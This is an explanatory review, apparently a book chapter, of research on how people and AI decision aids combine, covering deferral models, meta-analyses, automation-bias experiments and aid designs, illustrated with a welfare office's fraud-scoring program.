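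The system needs a record of how the program and the person perform on the same cases. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that good probability estimates cannot replace this record. The theorem assumes that both parties are calibrated, meaning that of the claims each rates as 70 per cent likely to be fraudulent, 70 per cent are. Any fixed rule for combining their estimates into a yes or no, such as averaging them or following the more confident party, will still do worse in some settings than the less accurate party. The only exceptions are rules that always follow the same party, apart from cases where someone is completely certain.

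A calibrated estimate can be wrong for exactly the cases in which the other party disagrees. Suppose the program gives 100 claims a 70 per cent chance of fraud, and the caseworker doubts that 30 of them are fraudulent. She might think so because she knows who pays late, in which case all 30 could be honest, or because she believes a false story, in which case all 30 could be fraudulent. The program could be calibrated either way, so its estimates alone do not show whether she is right. The exception for certainty suggests giving the second party the modest role of stepping in only when the first has made an obvious mistake.

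Even a good record of a person's accuracy goes out of date, because people get tired. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from about 83 per cent in the early morning to 72 per cent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks a person's recent results and defers to that person less when accuracy drops, but they tested it only on simulated experts. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models experts who can take only a limited number of cases, so the downside of deferring another one depends on how busy they already are.

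The penalty for using a person's time can decide whether the person has any role at all. Gao and colleagues used data from radiologists reading chest X-rays to train a system that chose between the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with AI help. They scored diagnoses from 0 to 1. With no penalty for a radiologist's time, the system used a radiologist in 94 per cent of test cases for one type of lung abnormality. With a penalty of 0.02 points per case, the share fell to 54 per cent, and with a penalty of 0.10 it fell to zero. The radiologists' skill was the same throughout, so the fall was due only to the penalty.

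Learning to defer also wastes information whenever a case requires combining what the machine knows with what the expert knows. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four possible answers, determined by two yes-or-no facts. The machine knows one fact and the expert knows the other, so each can narrow the answer to two options and is right half the time. The system is also right only half the time, however it divides the cases between them. If the expert tells the machine the second fact, the machine is always right.

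Pugnana and colleagues therefore propose "learning to ask", in which the system decides when to ask a person for information and then makes the prediction itself. The caseworker might enter that the employer pays late, and the program would recalculate. This could produce better decisions than dividing up the claims, but the program would make the final judgment.

### Human involvement as a kind of computation

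*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses oracle machines to model how much of a decision depends on a person, which accuracy models largely leave out. An oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation, is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. In the paper, the person is that source. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs, and stopping the program does not count as an output.

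Arrangements are classified by the number of real queries. Each type corresponds to a mathematical relation between what the person computes and what the whole system computes.

| Type | Real queries | Mathematical form | Route planner | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Total function: the input alone fixes the output | The driver accepts or refuses one route | The caseworker accepts or rejects a suspension |
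| Endpoint action | One, whose answer is the output | Many-one reduction | The driver picks from several routes | She reads the score and chooses what to do |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | Turing reduction | The driver and the planner work out times, stops and routes together | The program asks about the employer, recalculates and asks again |

By this test, the caseworker with two buttons and the caseworker with a midnight deadline are in the same position. Baum and Laux would call one a gate and the other a switch, but both can only let the program's proposal through or stop it. This is a useful warning about approval screens, but it undervalues the power to stop a proposal, because the warehouse worker can pay his rent if the caseworker rejects the suspension.

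The number of queries is also a poor measure of what a person can manage. Twenty yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to one choice from a list of 1,048,576 options, but no one could use the list. More questions do not guarantee more influence either, since a series of small questions may hardly affect the result. Chiodo and colleagues still favour involved interaction, because each real query lets the person bring in their own values and shows some of what the program is doing.

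They argue that this benefit has an unavoidable drawback. When the person and the program exchange many questions and answers, the record shows more of how the system reached its result, but it becomes harder to tell whose contribution caused it. If the person makes only one choice, at the end, their contribution is easy to identify, but the rest of the process may remain opaque.

Chiodo and colleagues argue for this trade-off informally but do not prove it. An office that kept a full record could rerun a claim with one of the caseworker's answers changed and see whether the suspension still followed. This would often show how much that answer mattered, although a different answer might trigger new questions that nobody had answered. Simple arrangements may also make responsibility look clearer than it is, as in the police searches that Wagner described.

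## Experiments on following and rejecting advice

In an experiment, researchers can compare the results of people who use an aid with those of similar people who work without it, a comparison missing from the benefits office's log. They can also deliberately make the aid give wrong advice and count how many people follow it.

### Assisted people compared with people and AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. Each result compares people who used generative AI, which produces text or images, with people who worked alone. The differences are measured in Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary within a group), with a small correction for small samples.

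Suppose unaided caseworkers average 60 out of 100 on a test of difficult claims, with a standard deviation of 10. Across all the results, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), and a gain of that size would raise the caseworkers' average to 65.3. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted caseworker would beat about 70 per cent of unassisted ones.

That is augmentation, but complementarity, which Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy, is harder to achieve. Few experiments test for it because few measure the AI alone. In the 171 results that allow the comparison, people with AI did worse on average than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). If the program alone scored 70 on the caseworkers' test, an effect of this size would mean that caseworkers using it scored 66.5.

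The same three researchers had found this pattern before generative AI was common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI assistance did better than people without it by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23. The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that more capable models have not closed the gap by themselves. The margins of error around the earlier estimate (−0.23) and the later one (−0.35) overlap, so the results don't show that the gap has grown.

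The better performer is a demanding standard because the researchers identify it after seeing each experiment's results. When the person and the AI are nearly equal, chance can determine which one does better. An office choosing between them in advance would sometimes choose wrongly.

AI agents did most of the work for the 2026 analysis, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an AI from another developer check 30 more. The second AI agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions about abstracts and 83 per cent of those about full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks suggest that the numbers were copied accurately, but they are weaker evidence that the right papers were chosen, since two AI systems may make the same mistake. The agents considered only peer-reviewed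 papers in English. Smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits from assistance, perhaps because small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, so the estimate of 0.53 may be too high.

An average is also a poor guide to any one workplace. In both analyses, more than 90 per cent of the variation between results came from real differences between experiments, not from chance. One experiment in the 2024 analysis used the same screen, and an AI of the same accuracy, for several tasks. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time both when spotting fake hotel reviews and when identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. On the birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

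In 2024 data from Vaccaro and colleagues, people assisted by AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone when people were better at the task (an effect size of 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (an effect size of 0.54). The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong about it. An office that buys a program because it outperforms the staff may therefore get worse results from staff using the program than from the program alone. The findings also give some experimental support to Bainbridge's doubts about asking operators to check a machine that does the job better than they do.

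The type of task matters too. In the 2024 data, assisted people fell short of the better performer by 0.27 when they chose between set options, as the caseworker does. When they created something, such as a text or an image, they were ahead by 0.19, but that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. The analysis describes such comparisons as exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

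### Wrong advice on purpose

An assisted person can do worse than the AI alone only by rejecting some of its good advice. But someone who rejects good advice may also be accepting bad advice, and a total score does not show how often they make each mistake. To measure the two separately, researchers have to control when the advice is wrong.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran experiments that collected 9,593 answers from 1,372 people, using questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many people say ten cents instead of the correct answer, five cents.

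In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone. Another 238 could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the same screen. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

People without the chatbot answered 45.8 per cent of the questions correctly. People with access to it answered 71.0 per cent correctly when it was right, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, a loss of about 14 (15 in the paper's abstract). They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

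Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it. Across all their experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 73.2 per cent of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 19.7 per cent of the time, and rejected it but still answered wrongly 7.1 per cent of the time.

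These agreement rates overstate the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones people are drawn to anyway and people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. If the chatbot affected only those who consulted it, the 14-point loss comes from about 53 per cent of the answers. Consulting the chatbot when it was wrong would then have lowered accuracy by about 27 points, which is a large effect but much smaller than the 79.8 per cent agreement rate.

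Calling this "surrender" is also a claim about people's thinking, which the experiments did not observe directly. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer at once.

People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not reliably fall when the chatbot happened to give them more wrong answers. A caseworker who feels sure after reading a fraud score may therefore be no better informed than before.

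Later experiments added a time limit for some people, and rewards and feedback for others. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot when they consulted it.

| Conditions | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% |
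| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The time limit made people less accurate, but there was no reliable evidence that it made them less selective about the chatbot's advice. On a question without the chatbot, accuracy fell from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent, a drop of about 14 points. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy fell from 80.0 to 71.3 per cent when the chatbot was right and from 20.4 to 12.1 per cent when it was wrong, a drop of 8 to 9 points in each case.

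Rewards and feedback helped more. Shaw and Nave paid people 20 cents for each correct answer, with a chance to win $20, and told them after each question whether they had got it right. These people rejected 42.3 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, about twice as many as people without rewards or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. But they still followed most of the wrong answers. Since the same people received both rewards and feedback, the experiment cannot show which helped.

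*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes a similar effect of rewards. The AI's advice was usually wrong, and access to it made people much more confident and much less accurate. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, people consulted the AI less, answered more accurately and were somewhat more willing to leave a question open. The paper concludes that the AI makes people less willing, but not less able, to use their own judgment. The caseworker cannot leave a question open by asking for documents, because her two buttons only let her accept or reject a suspension.

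### Expertise and training

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether 27 radiologists would resist bad advice in their own field. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. They were shown suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

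*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, breaks the results down by experience. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7 per cent of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Experience therefore helped considerably when the suggestion was wrong, but even very experienced radiologists then got more than half of the cases wrong.

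The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging noted as a limitation that the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI. The drop from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent therefore combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and there is no way to separate the two. Shaw and Nave could separate them because some of their participants worked alone.

In a later eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, as Sánchez describes it, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the typical reader found 71 per cent unaided but only 39 per cent with the AI. The readers apparently took the lack of a mark to mean that nothing was there. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the study had only ten readers and AI errors were unusually common in its test set. But the result suggests that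 an aid can mislead people even when it makes no recommendation. A low fraud score could likewise lead a caseworker to give a file less attention than if she had seen no score.

Sánchez cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to trust advice.

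In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model-Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

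In the preprint of the trial, which NEJM AI later published, diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9 per cent among physicians given error-free recommendations and 73.3 per cent among those given some flawed ones. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The second group received flawed recommendations on only half of its cases, so the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. The course did not fully protect these physicians from flawed advice. It may have helped, but the trial cannot show whether it did, because every participant had taken it.

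### Good advice that people do not use

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), fifty American physicians worked through up to six difficult cases in an hour, using their normal reference sources. Half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the trial took place in late 2023. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in marked the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

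The physicians' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

The trial did not measure whether the physicians ignored good advice. Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompts may explain much of the gap. The researchers had refined their prompts to GPT-4 over several attempts, while the physicians wrote their own without any training from the researchers. Nine of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group had used it once or never. Some physicians may therefore have received much worse advice than the 92 per cent implies. Others may have stuck to their first impression when the model disagreed. Sánchez rightly treats all these explanations as untested.

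The result may also depend on the task. In a later trial, 92 physicians made decisions about tests and treatment in five complex cases, and NEJM Clinician reports that those with GPT-4 scored significantly higher than those without it. In *Better Together*, a hospital press release about the trial, Jacqueline Mitchell (2025) adds that the physicians with GPT-4 spent more time on their cases. This suggests that they were not simply copying its answers.

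Other evidence suggests that people give advice too little weight. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* summarises earlier research which found that people usually move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer, even when moving halfway would make them more accurate. The ChatBench participants whom Kong and colleagues studied also gave the AI much less weight than it deserved. Shaw and Nave's participants, however, followed four wrong answers out of five. Timing may explain part of the difference. In a typical experiment on advice, people commit to an answer before they hear the adviser's, but Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before forming any view, and the ones who asked were probably those who felt they needed help. A physician with a diagnosis already in mind is more like the people in a typical experiment, while a caseworker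 who sees "suspend" before opening the file is more like Shaw and Nave's participants.

One person can also both follow bad advice and reject good advice. Suppose the program is right about 80 of 100 claims, and the caseworker accepts 72 of its right proposals and 16 of its wrong ones. She rejects the other 12, of which 8 were right and 4 were wrong. She ends up right about 76 claims, four fewer than the program alone. When there are only two options, rejecting a wrong proposal corrects a mistake and rejecting a right one creates a mistake, so she improves on the program only if more than half of the proposals she rejects are wrong.

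Telling her to trust the program more would not solve this. If she accepted everything, she would match its 80 but catch none of its errors. To do better than 80, she has to get better at choosing which proposals to reject, and Shaw and Nave's participants who received rewards and feedback showed that people can improve at this. Other experiments have tested how much changes to the aid itself can help.

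### When following is reasonable

Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their figures support this. In their first experiment, people with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time answered about 51 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 46 per cent for people working alone. If people kept behaving in the same way, they would do better with the chatbot than alone as long as it was right more than 36 per cent of the time. If it was right 90 per cent of the time, they would answer about 67 per cent of questions correctly.

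The threshold is different for people who try harder. In the third experiment, people with rewards and feedback answered 64.2 per cent of questions correctly when they had no chatbot. They would gain from having it only if it was right more than about 53 per cent of the time. Most commercial systems would pass either threshold on questions like these, so an employee who follows such a system without much thought may be acting reasonably. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had also just seen ten good suggestions in a row, which gave them some reason to trust the eleventh.

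Researchers set the rate of wrong advice high so that they have enough errors to study. The advice was wrong in about half of Shaw and Nave's questions, 12 of Dratsch's last 40 mammograms, and half of the cases given to Qazi's second group. These experiments show that wrong advice can mislead people, but they cannot show how often it does so at work. Rare errors cause fewer bad decisions in total, although each one may be harder to catch because people have stopped expecting it.

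Real errors also follow patterns. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong at random, so its users could not learn which kinds of questions to double-check. The fraud program is wrong about people whose employers pay late, and a caseworker who notices this could check those files and accept most of the others. Experiments with random errors may therefore underestimate what an attentive person can learn over several months. They also don't capture a kind of unfairness, because people who usually follow a program with patterned errors will repeatedly make mistakes about the same claimants.

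The stakes were low as well. A wrong answer cost people at most 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery, and no patient's treatment depended on the radiologists' ratings or the physicians' written cases. People might be more careful at work. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* summarises research suggesting that holding people accountable for accuracy reduces over-reliance. But people who are accountable at work often don't get the immediate feedback that Shaw and Nave provided. A caseworker who wrongly stops a payment may hear about it months later, if the claimant appeals, and she may never hear about a fraudulent claim that she let through.

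According to Medical Economics, an essay in the medical journal JAMA uses this kind of evidence to make the bold claim that where AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, it is also better than physicians who use it. The 2024 meta-analysis is consistent with this claim. However, many of these experiments leave out the main reason for keeping a person involved, which is that the person can get information the model lacks. In Goh's trial, GPT-4 and the physicians worked from the same written cases, and no one could examine the patient or ask another question. Similarly, the caseworker's advantage over the fraud program is that she can telephone the employer, and an experiment that gives both of them the same file cannot measure how much the call helps.

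## Experiments that change the design of the aid

The benefits office could keep its fraud program and change only what the caseworker sees, when she sees it, and what she must do before closing a file. These changes affect how much of the decision she still makes herself.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A decision aid can hide its proposal until the user has recorded their own answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's estimates alongside each image. The other eight entered a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the estimates.

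When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its estimates from the start reported that finding 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who committed to a judgment first. The AI flagged a finding only if its confidence was at least 60 per cent, so the researchers could measure the flag's influence by comparing findings just above and just below that threshold, which should have looked much alike to a radiologist. At the threshold, a flag raised the chance of a positive report by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI's estimates first and by 11 points among those who committed first.

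Committing to an answer first reduced the AI's influence, but the radiologists who did so then made little use of it. They revised 70 of their 10,560 assessments, or about 5 per cent of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. Many of the answers they kept were probably wrong, since the AI alone was more accurate than either group. On the findings with the most reliable answers, radiologists who saw the AI first were right more often than those who committed first when the AI was right (96 against 94 per cent), but less often when it was wrong (62 against 66 per cent). Committing first took no longer on average, although working speeds varied so much that a small experiment could have missed a difference. The radiologists who committed first also rated the AI as less useful.

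This order of work would also help the benefits office estimate the program's influence, because the log would show what the caseworker thought before and after she saw the proposal. The estimate would be fair only if she took as much care over her first answer as she would without the program.

### Slowing people down

Asking for an answer first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgment and prompts people to think. Doctors already used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI aids in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI that was right three quarters of the time offered suggestions with explanations. Some people saw these at once, while others first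 had to click a button, give their own answer or wait 30 seconds.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy that people lost to bad advice, but it did not reliably change accuracy across all questions. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67 per cent with forcing. Forcing may make people hesitate over good advice as well as bad.

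The three forcing designs did not differ reliably. A 30-second wait would add 20 minutes to the caseworker's work over forty proposals, and she might not spend that time thinking about the cases. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and people who liked and trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An office that lets its staff vote on which design to use could therefore end up with the one that protects claimants least.

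Buçinca and colleagues checked whether forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, these people chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11 per cent of the time with forcing, up from 2 per cent without it. Other people improved only from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. But both groups made similar gains in finding the right ingredient, so the evidence for unequal benefits is mixed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

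### Explaining the advice

A pause is the same length whether the advice is good or bad, whereas an explanation should help people tell the difference. Early results were disappointing. In the meal experiment, the group that followed 64 per cent of the wrong suggestions saw an explanation with each one. The AI was wrong because it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. The screen listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a careful reader could have noticed that one was missing, but few people did.

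*Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which 200 people guessed professions from short biographies with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance on easy decisions, but they became less useful as decisions got harder and may have increased over-reliance on the hardest ones. People need some idea of the correct answer before they can judge an argument for a wrong answer. If the program explained that it proposed suspension because deposits doubled in March, the caseworker would know the basis for the proposal, but not that the employer pays late.

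Newer evidence from radiology is more encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
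|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| The five likeliest diagnoses, each briefly justified | 65% for the top one | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians catch the model's mistakes, but in their experiment it did so only in comparison with a list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed about the same share of wrong answers as those who saw only a single diagnosis, though they followed more of the right ones. These comparisons are rough because GPT-4 gave a wrong diagnosis in only four to seven cases per format.

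GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, which could account for some of the gain. The step-by-step format kept its advantage after the researchers adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy. But the advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, perhaps because this removed the cases where advice mattered most. The best format improved the radiologists' performance, but GPT-4 alone still outperformed every group.

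The poor result for the list of five is surprising because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop looking for diagnoses that are not on it.

### Signalling when to doubt

A warning about a particular piece of advice could direct the caseworker's attention to the files that need it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, after finding that a training course did not fully protect physicians from flawed advice. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of them.

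The trial's design had two parts: a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, and a traffic light beside each recommendation. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models from different companies rate their confidence in the recommendation, and their average sets the colour. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100 per cent, and green if all three models are fully confident.

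Physicians who saw the reminder and the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, flawed recommendations had lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points. The warnings might therefore offset about half of that drop, although the two trials used different models and physicians.

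The result does not show whose judgment improved. A physician who sees a red light may re-examine the patient's symptoms, or may just trust three models over one. The lights may also work unusually well on planted errors, because the other models did not make them. Models trained on similar data can make the same mistake. If all three treated doubled deposits as proof of hidden income, the warehouse worker's file would get a green light, and the caseworker would have less reason to open it. The reminder takes almost no computation, but the lights require three models to check every case. Physicians saw both together, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

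### Choosing from a shorter menu

Pauses, explanations and warnings all leave the person to work out when the AI is wrong. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) present an aid that avoids this problem. It removes the options an AI rates worst, and the person must choose from the rest.

They tested it on 1,600 people, each of whom played ten rounds of a firefighting game. The board is a forest of 100 squares, some of them burning. On each turn, the player puts out the fire on one square. The other fires may spread to healthy squares next to them, and each burns out by itself after three turns. The score is the number of healthy squares left when no fires remain, so a good player looks for the fire that threatens the most healthy squares and ignores one that is about to burn out.

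An AI agent that has learned the game rates each burning square by how well things are likely to go if the player chooses it. The aid rescales these ratings so that the best square gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It then offers the best square and every other square that meets this condition:

rating + W ≥ 1 − ε

ε (epsilon) is a setting between 0 and 1 that controls the menu's length, and W is a small random boost, redrawn each turn. The player sees the remaining fires in faded colours and cannot select them.

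Suppose five squares are burning, with ratings of 1, 0.95, 0.88, 0.40 and 0. If ε is 0.10 and the boost is negligible, the player chooses between the top two. Raising ε to 0.15 adds the square rated 0.88. At 1 the player can choose any fire, and at 0 the AI's top-rated square is usually the only choice. Even when ε is fixed, the number of choices changes from turn to turn. The player has only one when the AI rates a square well above the rest, and several when the top ratings are nearly tied.

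If ε is too low, the AI in effect plays alone, and if it is too high, players are free to make their usual mistakes. Straitouri and colleagues look for the best value with a bandit algorithm, which tries to find it without using too many games to test the others. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler similarly wants to find the machine that pays best without wasting too many coins on the rest.

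There are infinitely many values to try, but the random boost makes the search manageable. Without it, a tiny increase in ε could suddenly add a square to the menu. With it, the increase only makes the square slightly more likely to appear. The researchers prove that average results therefore change smoothly: the difference between two values of ε is never more than a fixed multiple of the distance between them. A bad result at 0.75 is then also evidence against 0.74. The algorithm uses this fact as follows:

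1. Split the range from 0 to 1 into halves, and have people play at the midpoint of each, 0.25 and 0.75.
2. Discard a half if its result is so far below the best that it is unlikely to contain the best value.
3. Split what remains into halves again, and repeat with more games at each midpoint and a stricter rule for discarding.

In the researchers' version, each midpoint gets 4 games in the first round, 16 in the second and 64 in the third. They ran the algorithm on results from games people had already played, and it got closer to the best value than a method that spread the same number of games evenly. One run was limited to 30,000 games. A benefits office would struggle to tune a menu this way, because it handles fewer cases and may wait months to learn whether a decision was right.

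With the best value of ε, players did 29.65 per cent better than people without the aid and 2.31 per cent better than the AI agent alone. These percentages refer roughly to squares lost to fire, not to the final score. If an unaided player lost 50 squares, a player with the menu would lose about 35 and the AI about 36. The gain over the AI is small, but it is complementarity, which people seldom achieve when the AI is far better at the task than they are, as it was here. The result also fits the meta-analytic finding that people and AI do better when they handle separate parts of a task. The researchers picked the best value after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate its benefit, but several other values also beat the AI.

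Players did best with ε near 0.1, when they could choose only among squares that the AI rated almost as highly as its top choice. Straitouri and colleagues describe ε as controlling the level of human agency. Under that definition, having fewer squares to choose from always means less agency, so players had rather little agency when they did best.

But a menu could give the caseworker more agency than accept and reject buttons do. She would have to compare the options, because there would be no single proposal to approve without thinking, and her choice would determine what happened next. The players in the firefighting game also wanted to save the forest, and the menu helped them save more of it.

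The menu's great weakness is that the person cannot override it. Suppose the program rates continuing the payment poorly and offers the caseworker only "suspend" and "request documents". She phones the employer and learns that the wages came late, but she cannot choose to continue the payment, so the decision no longer reflects her reasons. Straitouri and colleagues did not test for this problem, because the player and the AI in their game worked from the same board and toward the same goal.

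A "none of these" button would let the caseworker choose an option outside the menu, but she would again have to judge when to distrust the program. The office could instead require certain options, such as leaving a payment alone, to stay on the menu at all times. A menu increases her agency when it removes options that she would reject on reflection. This rule would protect the option that matters most to the claimant, though it might reduce the gain in accuracy.

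### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that decision aids present the options without recommending one. He imagines two friends with good judgment. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most decision aids behave like Bluster and should behave more like Prudence, an approach he calls "evaluative AI".

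With such an aid, the caseworker might enter "late wages" as her explanation for the March deposits. The program could show her that the February deposits were unusually low, which supports her explanation, and that the March money came from two different payers, which counts against it. She could then test "second job" in the same way. Miller bases the design on research showing that experts come up with a few likely explanations by intuition and then look for evidence about each. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, when people have time to explore, but the caseworker does not have that time with forty proposals.

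Tests of the idea have had mixed results. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people given evidence for and against each option made more accurate decisions than people given recommendations with explanations. They relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but also slightly less when it was right. They also paid more attention to the aid's evidence than to their own background knowledge, although the design is meant to draw on people's expertise. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports no significant improvement in decisions. That aid showed its evidence only on request, and people made limited use of it.

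*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) examined which mistakes people make as well as how many. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy was similar whether people received recommendations, evidence or no help, but recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people needed before they said the theme was present.

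The researchers measured this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes:

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, F is the share of false ones, and Z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Suppose one caseworker catches 70 of 100 fraudulent claims and wrongly stops 20 of 100 honest ones, while another catches 80 and wrongly stops 30. Both are right 150 times out of 200, and both have a sensitivity of 1.37. But their thresholds are 0.16 and −0.16 respectively, and the second caseworker leaves ten more honest people without their rent money.

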